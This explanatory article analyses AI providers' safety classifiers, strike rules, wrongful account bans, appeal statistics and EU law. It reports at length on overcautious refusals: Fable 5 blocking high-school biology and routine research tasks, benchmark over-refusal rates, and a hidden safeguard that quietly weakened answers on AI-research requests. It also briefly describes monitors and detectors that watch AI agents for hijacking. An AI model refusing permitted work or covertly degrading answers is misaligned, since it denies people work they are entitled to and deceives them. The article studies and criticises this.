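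Apple (2021) published an unusually careful strike rule for a system to detect known child abuse images in users' iCloud photo libraries. In a test on 100 million innocent photographs, the matching software produced three false matches. Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and required about 30 matches before anyone could look at an account, which put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion. By that arithmetic, the chance would stay that low even for someone with nearly six million photos. A person would still have had to confirm the matches before Apple disabled the account. Apple permanently shelved the plan after a public controversy, 9to5Mac reports.

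Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* calls the calculation fairly reasonable for accidental errors but useless against someone who deliberately makes innocent images that match. Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* warns that the software may not treat all images alike, a problem that matters more for toxicologists. If one person's photos are unusually prone to false matches, neither the average error rate nor the one-in-a-trillion figure applies to that person.

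#### Why one user's errors come together

An AI system's classifier is likely to make repeated errors on the same users. A toxicologist uses the same alarming vocabulary every day, so a classifier that wrongly flags it once will probably do so again. Classifiers often learn superficial features that happened to predict the right answer in training. Wilde reports that experimental software for sorting seized abuse material also flagged flowers, an error that would constantly affect a florist.

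Flags can also cluster within conversations. Anthropic checks attached files too, so one lecture handout could cause several flags in an afternoon. A user who rewords a refused question three times might get four strikes for a single question.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software that watches AI agents for signs that an attacker has taken control of them. When 2 percent of cases were attacks and the rest were ordinary, 11.7 percent of the cases one detector flagged were actual attacks. When the harmless cases all resembled attacks, that share, called precision, fell to 3.9 percent. A toxicologist's messages are likewise harmless but resemble harmful ones.

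Clustering makes repeated flags much weaker evidence than they seem. In the first example, a single flag raised the odds that a user was malicious to 1 to 111. If a second flag were independent, it would multiply the odds by 900 again, raising the probability that the user was malicious to 89 percent. But if both flags have the same innocent cause, such as the user's job, the second adds almost nothing. A provider that treats them as independent will feel confident about banning someone who is almost certainly innocent.

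Requiring more strikes before a ban doesn't stop mistaken bans from falling mostly on specialists. Suppose 1 percent of innocent users are specialists, and 1 percent of their messages are wrongly flagged, compared with an average of 0.05 percent across all innocent users. If everyone sends 1,000 messages, specialists make up about 55 percent of the innocent users with three or more strikes. With a five-strike limit, far fewer innocent users are banned, but more than 99 percent of them are specialists. The provider would see fewer mistaken bans and might conclude that the rule was working well.

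A better approach is to look for a different kind of evidence, as verified access does. Waiting can also help. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* compares ways of responding to alarms on a network where few users are hackers. In its simulations, waiting for a calculated time before acting worked better than strike rules. An AI provider can wait more safely than a network administrator because its system can keep refusing dangerous requests while the provider gathers evidence.

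### When a ban beats a refusal

Low precision alone doesn't prove that bans are a mistake, because a few correct bans might prevent enough harm to justify many wrong ones. Let p be precision, B the harm that banning a malicious user averts beyond what refusals would have averted, and L the loss to a wrongly banned user. Banning a flagged user brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)L, so a ban beats a refusal when:

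pB > (1 − p)L

Dividing both sides by pL shows that B must be more than (1 − p)/p times L. This ratio is the number of innocent users confirmed for each malicious one, which is about six at a precision of 14 percent. Acting on the flag alone would require B to be 111 times L.

Doctors use the same rule. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent. By choosing that threshold, he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

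A provider can change all three terms:

- **Review raises p.** A second reviewer as good as the first, and truly independent, would raise precision from 14 to about 74 percent. B would then need to be only about a third of L.
- **Fast appeals lower L.** If the loss grows in proportion to the time without an account, cutting a 30-day wait to three days removes 90 percent of it. This helps only people who appeal and win, and a student who misses a deadline on the second day has still missed it.
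- **Displacement lowers B.** If nine out of ten banned misusers get equally good help elsewhere, the average ban achieves a tenth as much. At 14 percent precision, a ban on the one who doesn't move would have to avert about 62 times L.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how much bans help prevent misuse. A team of testers tries to get harmful answers out of a system. They keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and each time the developer adds hours to the time they have spent. A separate team determines how many hours to add by trying to get around the identity checks that stop banned users from returning. This method values a ban by the delay it causes. If opening a new account takes an hour, a ban does very little to stop someone willing to spend months on a project.

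In the same proposal, the developer temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests. The developer warns and then bans the user only if the requests continue. This fits the rule well because L is much smaller for a short suspension than for a permanent ban, so a suspension can be justified at a lower precision.

The National Research Council advised against using a formal cost-benefit analysis to decide on polygraph screening, partly because there is no scientific way to put some of the costs and benefits on a single scale. The same problem arises here, since B may include deaths and L may include a lost semester. The rule doesn't provide a way to compare them, but it can be used to work out what someone who favours a ban has to believe. Six wrongful bans for each correct one might be acceptable to prevent poisonings, but clearly not to prevent rude messages.

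### When the harm could be catastrophic

Someone worried about engineered pandemics could reply that B is millions of times L, not six times, in which case even a precision of 0.9 percent would justify a ban. The National Research Council accepts the underlying principle that missing a guilty person is worse the more damage that person could do. It says that thresholds that flag more people make the most sense when avoiding such misses is the main concern.

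But B is much smaller than the harm of the catastrophe. It equals that harm multiplied by the chance that a malicious user would cause the catastrophe, and by the share of that chance that a ban would remove but refusals would not. Suppose a catastrophe is as bad as ten million wrongful bans, a malicious user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, and that share is 1%. Then B is 100 times L, which is well above the ratio of six needed to justify a ban after review but just below the 111 needed to justify a ban on the flag alone.

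These inputs are invented, and making B ten times larger could justify banning on the flag alone. Even then, review would usually be better, because it takes ten minutes per account and spares about 95,000 innocent people a ban. If the provider suspends the account until the review is finished, a malicious user gains no extra time.

Clymer and colleagues find their kind of safety argument hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. A ban is also least useful against these harms, and refusing the requests is much more effective, because the user may have all the answers before the provider issues a ban.

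The severity of a possible catastrophe is almost no reason to refuse a question about public information. A textbook explanation of how a toxin works gives an attacker practically no ability they couldn't get elsewhere, so withholding it prevents almost no harm.

That leaves the more dangerous requests the user might make later, which a textbook question does little to predict. Suppose, generously, that malicious users ask such questions ten times as often as innocent users do. The odds that the asker is malicious then rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10,000, so B would have to be about 10,000 times L for a ban to pass the test. Even with the catastrophe just described, B is only 100 times L, which is too small by a factor of 100.

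The result changes if the user also describes a plan to poison someone, or asks for help with a failed attempt to make the toxin. Very few innocent people write such things, apart from some novelists and researchers, so p is far higher. B can also be large if the help requested goes beyond anything in a textbook.

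## How often classifiers stop legitimate questions

The strike-rule example assumed that a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of an ordinary user's messages, which is roughly the rate Anthropic has measured on real traffic. However, in 2026 Anthropic released a model whose classifier blocked a high-school exam question about natural selection in giraffes. These results differ mostly because of how much of biology Anthropic chose to block and who was asking.

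### Classifiers with a narrow target

Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples that it generates from written rules about which content to block and which to allow. It calls these rules a constitution, though they are separate from the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first paper on the method, describes a trial on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations. They also raised the cost of running the model by almost a quarter.

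*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor that uses less computing power. In the first stage, a very small classifier called a probe reads the model's internal activity as it processes text. The probe averages its score over neighbouring words, so one alarming term doesn't trigger it. If the average is high, a larger classifier reads the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores. A false alarm in the first stage only uses some extra computing time, so Anthropic can set a low threshold for the probe. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier.

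Anthropic ran this system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025. It flagged 0.05 percent of queries, or 1 in 2,000. Some of those queries may have been malicious, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05 percent.

The drop from 0.38 to 0.05 percent overstates the improvement since 2025, because the older trial sampled whole conversations, which can contain many queries. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design, it flagged 0.073 percent of queries.

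These classifiers screened only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most of the traffic they screened was unrelated to science. Their average flag rate is therefore a poor guide to how often they flag scientists' questions. In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and some conventional classifiers to flag the same share of ordinary conversations, and the probe flagged more of the harmless scientific requests than the conventional classifiers did.

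Google has published figures showing a similar difference in cybersecurity. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary prompts but 6.7 percent of harmless security questions, such as how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. On longer harmless conversations about security, the rate was 11.5 percent. The probe also missed 8.6 percent of short attack requests. These rates come from test sets and could differ on live traffic.

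Google's researchers deliberately accepted this imbalance. In their overall score, a false flag on an ordinary prompt counts 25 times as much as one on a harmless security question. The examples they used to set the probe's threshold included ordinary prompts and attacks, but no harmless security questions. This is a reasonable choice for refusals, since few people ask such questions and a refusal does each of them little harm. If a provider used the same flags to ban people, most of those banned by mistake would be security staff and students.

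### Fable 5 and a whole blocked subject

Anthropic had long blocked only a small selection of questions related to bioweapons. When it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began sending most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It was no longer sure that the narrower block was enough, because its models had become better at practical scientific work and it worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with risky research. Anthropic admitted that the new safeguards were too broad, but said it preferred to release the model sooner.

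The company reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure covers every blocked subject, including hacking, and depends heavily on what people use the model for. If 3 percent of sessions involved biology and the classifier blocked all of them, the overall rate would be only 3 percent, but a student who used the model just for biology would be blocked in every session.

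Outside tests found much higher rates on scientific material. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 and three other models on thousands of medical questions. An unsigned and undated web report, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, covers 120 multiple-choice questions from eight school and university subjects.

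| Questions | Share that Fable 5 refused | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms | 99.4% | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| Microscope images of tissue | 41.5% | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| Abstracts of medical papers | 20.0% | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| US medical licensing exam style | 17.4% | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | *Safety-Classifier Measurement* |
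| Virology | 11 of 15 | *Safety-Classifier Measurement* |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | *Safety-Classifier Measurement* |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 | *Safety-Classifier Measurement* |

The small test has only 15 questions per subject, so chance could explain the gap between high-school biology and virology, but not the contrast with mathematics and philosophy. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

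Okonkwo and colleagues found that the refusals had little to do with difficulty. Of the licensing-style questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, 83 percent were answered correctly by all three other models. Of the questions it refused, 92 percent tested basic science, such as the anatomy and pharmacology a pharmacology student would ask about, compared with 45 percent of those it answered. Questions about a particular patient were more likely to be answered.

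The rare-disease results were less predictable. Of the three cases describing people with Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, Fable 5 answered two and refused one. When the researchers asked the refused questions again in plainer words, without casting the model as a doctor's assistant, 91 percent still failed.

These refusals puzzled the researchers because Anthropic had said a weaker model would answer instead, and none ever did. The researchers were probably using Anthropic's programming interface, where developers have to set up fallbacks themselves, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. So a student might have received an answer from Opus in Claude's own app but no answer in another company's app built on Fable 5.

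*Claude's Benchmark Problems* also describes broader tests by outside evaluators. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8 percent of a varied set of tasks. The fallback rate was about 35 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly every biology and cybersecurity question. On one set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 percent when Opus answered the questions it refused and 56 percent when refusals counted as failures. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists that set among four tests that refusals particularly affected.

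Fable 5 answered all 15 computer-security questions in the small test, but these were textbook questions. Anthropic designed its security classifier to stop practical work such as building attack tools, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the other security results.

### Safeguards that users could not see

Users knew when Fable 5 had blocked a biology question. But at launch, the model would "limit effectiveness" on requests about developing advanced language models without telling the user, as Anthropic had disclosed in a technical document. AI researchers objected strongly because a user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or a safeguard had weakened the answer.

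Anthropic reversed the policy within days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's promise that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

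Anthropic explained that it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to learn its limits, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives. When the company apologised, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "users may experience more false positives" while it refined the visible version.

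Visible safeguards are still better for innocent users despite that drawback, because users can work around a mistaken refusal, whereas a hidden error could end up in a student's coursework. Hidden safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims, because answers that a safeguard has quietly made worse are harder to count than refusals.

### The August retraining

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewrote the rules to specify in detail which harmless uses are exempt, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products.

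The process shows where the errors come from. Take the student's question about how botulinum toxin blocks nerve signals. Each stage of building the classifier could cause it to fail:

- **The rules.** If the constitution says to block nearly all biology, a classifier that applies it perfectly will stop the student. The error is in the instruction.
- **The training data.** The rules might allow textbook pharmacology, but the artificial examples may contain few harmless questions that mention toxins. The classifier could then learn that the word itself is a warning sign.
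- **The safety margin.** The classifier may correctly give the question a low score and still block it, because of Anthropic's deliberate margin.

The revision addressed all three. Better rules and data can remove errors without reducing safety, but loosening the boundary lets through more harmless requests and possibly more harmful ones too.

Anthropic did not publish the share of harmful requests the classifier missed before and after the change. It said only that it had verified that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The 85 percent cut in fallbacks is hard to judge without knowing how much the change reduced safety, since switching the classifier off would have cut fallbacks by 100 percent. The company also didn't say how many fallbacks there had been or what share of the remaining ones were mistakes.

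Professional biologists gained much less than students did. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data, tested the later Fable 5.1 on the day of its release. It found that the model refused every one of its longest tasks and answered only 7 of 100 in one set. The model almost always refused work on how viruses evade immunity, which is clearly dual-use, but it also refused to assess how a person's genetic variants affect their response to drugs. It did not refuse tasks involving mice or zebrafish.

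The same test shows that a refusal rate can also depend on the agent program the model runs in. Fable 5.1 refused 49 percent of one set of tasks when LatchBio ran it in one program and 17 percent of the same set in another.

Anthropic lists biology among the areas where its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. That is compatible with LatchBio's results if the two are counting different things. Anthropic intends to block dual-use work in virology, toxicology and drug design, so it can count a blocked vaccine researcher as a correct result, while the researcher would call it a mistake. Any published false-positive rate depends on who decided which requests were legitimate. This matters more for bans than for refusals, because even if a provider has good reason to withhold an answer from a vaccine researcher, that doesn't justify closing the researcher's account.

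### Benchmarks for over-refusal

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier tests designed to measure refusals of harmless requests. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. OR-Bench expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts. Among the 32 models tested on it, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

RefusalBench controls for the wording of the question. In each of its 47 sets of three protein-design prompts, the task stays the same and only the target changes. The targets in a set might be a human protein involved in cancer, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin on a US government list of dangerous agents. If a model refuses the first prompt, the task or the general subject must have triggered the refusal, because the target is harmless.

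Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models in May 2026, running each prompt five times per model. The last column of the table subtracts refusals of harmless prompts from refusals of dual-use ones, so a high number means the model distinguishes between the two kinds.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
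| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3 |

Kimi and DeepSeek are at opposite ends of the range, but neither distinguishes much between safe and sensitive targets. Grok distinguishes them best. Refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so detection on this test could not improve.

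The dual-use prompts in the last column describe legitimate research, and a provider could reasonably answer some of them, so a high score there doesn't prove good judgement. The researchers therefore added 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse. Grok, GPT-5.5 and all the Claude models refused them every time. DeepSeek V3.2 refused only once in 75 attempts, so its perfect record on harmless prompts reflects a general willingness to answer.

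The prompts all concern protein design, which is close to the work that providers worry about, so these rates don't show how often biologists are refused in their everyday work. Even within protein design, refusal rates varied widely by task. Anthropic's models refused 10 percent of harmless prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 84 percent of those about designing enzymes.

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at LatchBio, tested AI agents on longer tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. The benchmark has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, such as designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which could help in developing antivenom. Another 46 tasks look ordinary, but the agent has to analyse the attached data to discover a danger, for instance that the protein it is supposed to produce is toxic.

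The researchers tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on routine and dangerous tasks. The combinations refused 7 to 74 percent of the routine tasks and 1 to 62 percent of the dangerous ones, and most refused the routine tasks at least as often as the dangerous ones. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more dangerous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. The researchers concluded that the safeguards reacted mainly to vocabulary.

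That conclusion fits the evidence, but the test was designed to be hard on the safeguards. The dangerous tasks contained no obvious warning words, so the results show that filters miss disguised requests, but not how they handle plainly worded ones. The paper also warns that an ideal system would not accept all of the routine tasks.

Most of the refusals came from the provider's outer filters, before the model had examined the task. GPT-5.5's filters blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4 percent.

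### Judging the answer instead of the asker

OpenAI's safe completions, the partial answers described earlier, are meant to reduce refusals by the model itself. OpenAI trains the model by scoring each answer for safety and helpfulness and multiplying the two scores, instead of teaching it to guess what the user intends.

Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores rewards the model for answers that are both safe and helpful. A dangerous answer scores zero for safety, so its total is zero however helpful it is. A flat refusal is safe but usually not very helpful. An explanation of how a toxin acts on a nerve, with nothing about making it, scores well on both measures. The model can give this answer without determining whether the user is a student or a would-be poisoner.

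This approach still depends on judging how much detail is dangerous, and it can't help when an outer filter stops the request first. If GPT-5.5 had the same kind of training as GPT-5, the filters are probably now the larger problem for biologists, based on the 40 and 4 percent figures from the agent test.

On RefusalBench's harmless prompts, the models refused 20 percent of the time on average and gave hedged or incomplete answers another 18 percent of the time. A benchmark that records only refusals would count those answers as successes, even if they left out what the researcher needed.

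A judgement about the answer is also no judgement about the person who asked, so it gives a provider little basis for a ban.

### From a flagged message to a banned user

The number of people who lose their accounts depends on how false flags are distributed among users, which these percentages don't measure. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05 percent of 10 million legitimate messages, or 5,000 messages, and the provider bans anyone who receives three flags. If 5,000 people receive one flag each, the provider bans nobody, but if 500 people receive ten each, it bans all 500.

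The tests suggest that real errors are closer to the second case, because they are heavily concentrated in biology and security. Fable 5's design also allows one question to produce several flags. After a fallback, the conversation stays with Opus, and a user who switches back to Fable may trigger the same safeguard again because the original question is still in the conversation.

Agents can trigger more refusals without the user typing anything. In its tests outside biosecurity, LatchBio found that most refusals came after Fable 5.1 had started work, typically after it had run four commands. Many came after it had opened a data file.

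However, a provider may never count such flags against the user, or a reviewer may dismiss them. Anthropic doesn't treat a block alone as a violation, so the August retraining may have prevented many fallbacks but no bans.

A provider may also use separate software to look for suspicious accounts, and this software makes errors too. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors, which are AI systems that read a conversation and score how suspicious it is. The researchers took artificial conversations in which an AI agent goes along with a harmful request and made copies in which it refuses at the first harmful step. Most of the models tested as monitors still flagged between 28 and 48 percent of these copies, though the researchers had aimed for a false-alarm rate of no more than 10 percent. One type of monitor usually gave the refusal message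 itself a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10.

Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider deciding whether to ban someone might reasonably disagree, because the users had asked for something harmful. A failed attempt to get help with a poisoning is still evidence of what the person wants.

But the monitor's reaction is a serious problem when the refusal was a mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks the student's question about nerve signals. A monitor then flags the conversation too, because it mentions a deadly toxin and ends in a refusal. The student has received no information but now has two marks on the account, the second largely because of the first. If the provider counts them as separate evidence, it could punish the student for the provider's mistake. A reviewer could prevent this by reading the question without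 the refusal and deciding whether the model should have answered it.

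## What enforcement statistics and appeals show

Counts of closed accounts measure bans directly, whereas classifier tests count flagged messages, many of which a provider may ignore. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it closed in each half-year, along with the number of appeals and the number of bans it reversed on appeal.

### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages in the table are calculated from the company's rounded totals.

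| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturns as a share of appeals | Overturns as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

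Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, but overturns rose about 25-fold. Anthropic published the totals without explaining them. It may have made more mistakes in 2026, reviewed appeals more generously, or worked through appeals left over from 2025. A single faulty rule could also have closed tens of thousands of accounts that staff later restored.

Anthropic has also changed how it describes the bans. In August 2025, it described them as enforcement of its usage policy (Anthropic, 2025). By January 2026, it had added its terms of service and its policy on supported regions (Anthropic, 2026), so the older totals may leave out some kinds of ban that the newer ones include. The change wouldn't explain the jump in 2026, because the description stayed the same from January to July.

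### Why the overturn rate is not an error rate

Anthropic's 10.6 percent figure for early 2026 is a share of appeals, and the company received only one appeal for every 29 bans. The figure therefore doesn't show that 10.6 percent of bans were wrong. It isn't a false-positive rate either, because calculating that rate would require the number of legitimate users, which Anthropic's enforcement figures don't include.

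People who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone banned. An innocent person who has lost months of work has more reason to appeal than somebody running a thousand fake accounts. If innocent people appeal more often, mistakes make up a smaller share of all bans than of appealed bans. But reviewers can also reject justified appeals, which would make the overturn rate lower than the true share of mistakes among appealed bans. And some innocent users never appeal, perhaps because they had a free account and switched to another chatbot.

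Anthropic also doesn't break the bans down by reason. Its help article on appeals lists three examples: repeated violations of the usage policy, violations of the terms of service, and creating an account from an unsupported location. Someone who signs up from a country where Claude isn't available can therefore lose the account without asking a harmful question. If a spammer creates fake accounts in bulk, each would presumably count as a separate ban.

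Anthropic says it sent 15,079 reports about child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026 to the US clearing house that handles them. Even if every report had led to a separate ban, those would be only about 1 in 750 bans. The figures don't show how many of the other bans followed questions about toxins, explosives or hacking.

#### What the figures can establish

If every overturned ban was a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 230 a day. That is 0.37 percent of all bans. The minimum could be slightly lower, because Anthropic may have reinstated some users who did break the rules, and some of the overturned bans may date from 2025.

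The published totals provide almost no useful maximum for the share of bans that were mistakes. Even if Anthropic was right to reject the other 356,000 appeals, the remaining 11 million bans went unchallenged, so in principle up to 97 percent of all bans could have been mistakes. Nobody should believe the share is that high.

A narrower estimate requires two guesses. Let a be the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and s the share of their appeals that succeed. Then:

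wrongful bans = overturns / (a × s)

| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrongful bans if all their appeals succeed | Wrongful bans if half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84,000 (0.7% of bans) | 168,000 (1.5%) |
| 10% | 420,000 (3.7%) | 840,000 (7.4%) |
| 3.5% | 1.2 million (11%) | 2.4 million (21%) |

The last row applies if wrongly banned users appeal no more often than other banned users, including spammers. That seems too pessimistic, so the first two rows are more plausible, but they differ by a factor of ten. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by re-examining a random sample of unappealed bans.

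A breakdown of the bans by reason would help even more. If 11 million of the bans were for fake accounts and nearly all of those were correct, most of the mistakes could be among the other 400,000. The average error rate would be low even if bans over the content of conversations were often wrong.

### What other companies publish

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, along with 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests. It also made 126,597 child-safety reports to a US clearing house. The page gives no totals for bans, appeals or overturned decisions.

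No AI Lockout's *Public Data*, compiled by a campaign against account closures, also found no OpenAI figures comparable to Anthropic's. It found Google's general rules on disabled accounts, which allow up to two appeals in some cases, but no figures for AI chat. Google says that its advertising business reduced incorrect suspensions by over 80 percent and resolved 99 percent of appeals within 24 hours, so the company is able to measure wrongful suspensions. The collection has no ban figures from any other AI company.

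European law requires further disclosures, which OpenAI publishes as spreadsheets covering users in the EU. It is hard to work out from these how many people were banned. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several actions, each counted separately. The company also reports warnings under the heading for suspension of service, so a user who only received a warning email is in the same category as one who lost access.

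The law also requires companies to report how accurate their automated moderation is. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that the violations behind account terminations "are typically a result of manual review" by trained staff, whose work internal experts check. It also said that a new moderation model had scored 42 percent better than the old one on an internal test. Neither statement gives an error rate for bans. The same report describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings. OpenAI may then close the account for repeated misuse. Because OpenAI says only "typically," it is unclear how many of those violations a person has checked.

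### How an appeal works

Suppose OpenAI closes the account of the student who asked about botulinum toxin. The closure email should contain an appeal link. If the student can't open the email, OpenAI offers an online form, and if no email arrived, the student has to contact support. Besides IDs, OpenAI asks how the student used the account and why the student thinks the closure was a mistake.

It also asks about any suspected unauthorised access, including the dates and the steps taken to secure the account. The answers could clear someone whose account was hijacked. A syllabus or lecture handout would be more useful to the student, whose own questions led to the ban, but only if the student can guess which conversation to explain.

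Anthropic's appeal form goes to the company's Safeguards team. The help article about it doesn't list the evidence that a user should supply.

#### Who decides, and how long it takes

OpenAI wrote in its 2024 report that a human agent reviews appeals against terminations. On its current policy page, OpenAI says only that it "may reassess" a decision in light of any new information. Anthropic says that its team "can further investigate" why it disabled an account. Neither company promises in these documents that the reviewer will have had no part in the original decision.

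OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* sets a target of 10 business days for reviewing appeals and allows more time for complex cases. It says OpenAI will follow up only if it needs more information or has something to add, so a user might wait without knowing whether anyone has looked at the case. Anthropic gives no target. Ten business days is a reasonable time to investigate a complicated account, but a student could have an exam before the review ends.

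#### If the appeal fails

OpenAI warns that asking for a review doesn't guarantee that a user will get the account back. It doesn't say how many times a user may appeal. In the forum thread *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a user reports that OpenAI rejected one appeal and refused to accept more. OpenAI may also take action against people who misuse its complaints process, such as by submitting clearly unfounded notices.

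Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't mention data exports in its article on account closures. seeyoshirun complains of losing access to conversations in *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*. Letting banned users retrieve their own notes would make a mistaken ban much less harmful, without giving malicious users any new answers.

Users can also challenge lesser sanctions. OpenAI includes an appeal link in its warning emails, while Anthropic asks people to appeal by email. A mistaken warning from OpenAI is worth contesting because further violations can lead to account closure. Anthropic bases its warnings to developers on violations across their entire account, so a developer may need to explain what customers did. If Anthropic has paused an organisation over unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review.

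### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 OpenAI suspended an unknown number of accounts by mistake. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status updates, shows that OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC. The problem affected logins and several parts of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At 15:19 OpenAI announced that "an issue" had caused incorrect suspensions and that it was restoring access.

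According to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), the incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI restored the accounts and emailed the users about their accounts and, where relevant, their subscriptions. The updates did not include the number of accounts affected or a specific cause.

A suspended user would have waited almost two hours to learn that the mistake was OpenAI's. This was still far quicker than an ordinary appeal, because OpenAI recognised that the suspensions had a common cause it needed to fix. When a classifier misjudges a single student, that student has to persuade the company that there was a mistake.

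The incident also shows that appeal statistics can miss errors. OpenAI restored these accounts on its own initiative, so a company that counts only successful appeals would leave them out. A fault like this affects many people at once, so a month with few errors is weak evidence that the next will have few.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users rights against online services that restrict their accounts. A service's duties depend on its type. A hosting service stores information that users supply, while an online platform also spreads that information to the public at the users' request. The table summarises the duties most relevant to bans, based on the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022).

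| Duty | Services bound | What the user should get |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | Hosting services, including platforms | The facts relied on, the rule broken, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the decision |
| Internal complaints | Online platforms | At least six months to complain free of charge, and a reasoned reply |
| Out-of-court settlement | Online platforms | A non-binding decision by a certified independent body |
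| Warning before suspension | Online platforms | A warning, in cases of frequent and manifestly illegal content |

The company must send the user a statement of reasons by the time the restriction starts, provided it has the user's contact details. The statement must be specific enough for the user to challenge the restriction effectively. "You violated our policies" would surely be too vague. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the company may not leave those decisions entirely to software.

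An out-of-court body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and can still go to court.

The DSA requires platforms to warn users before suspending them for frequently providing manifestly illegal content, but it doesn't give users a general right to a warning before every ban. Asking how a toxin works is legal, so the duty doesn't cover a ban for that question. Anthropic's promise to warn users before suspending them over illegal content closely matches the DSA's duty.

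The factors a platform must weigh in those cases would be useful more widely. They include the number of violations, their share of everything the user provided, how serious they are and, where possible, what the user intended. A provider applying this standard to strikes would treat ten flags among a toxicologist's 1,000 messages very differently from ten flags among twelve messages. It would also have to consider why the toxicologist sent the flagged messages.

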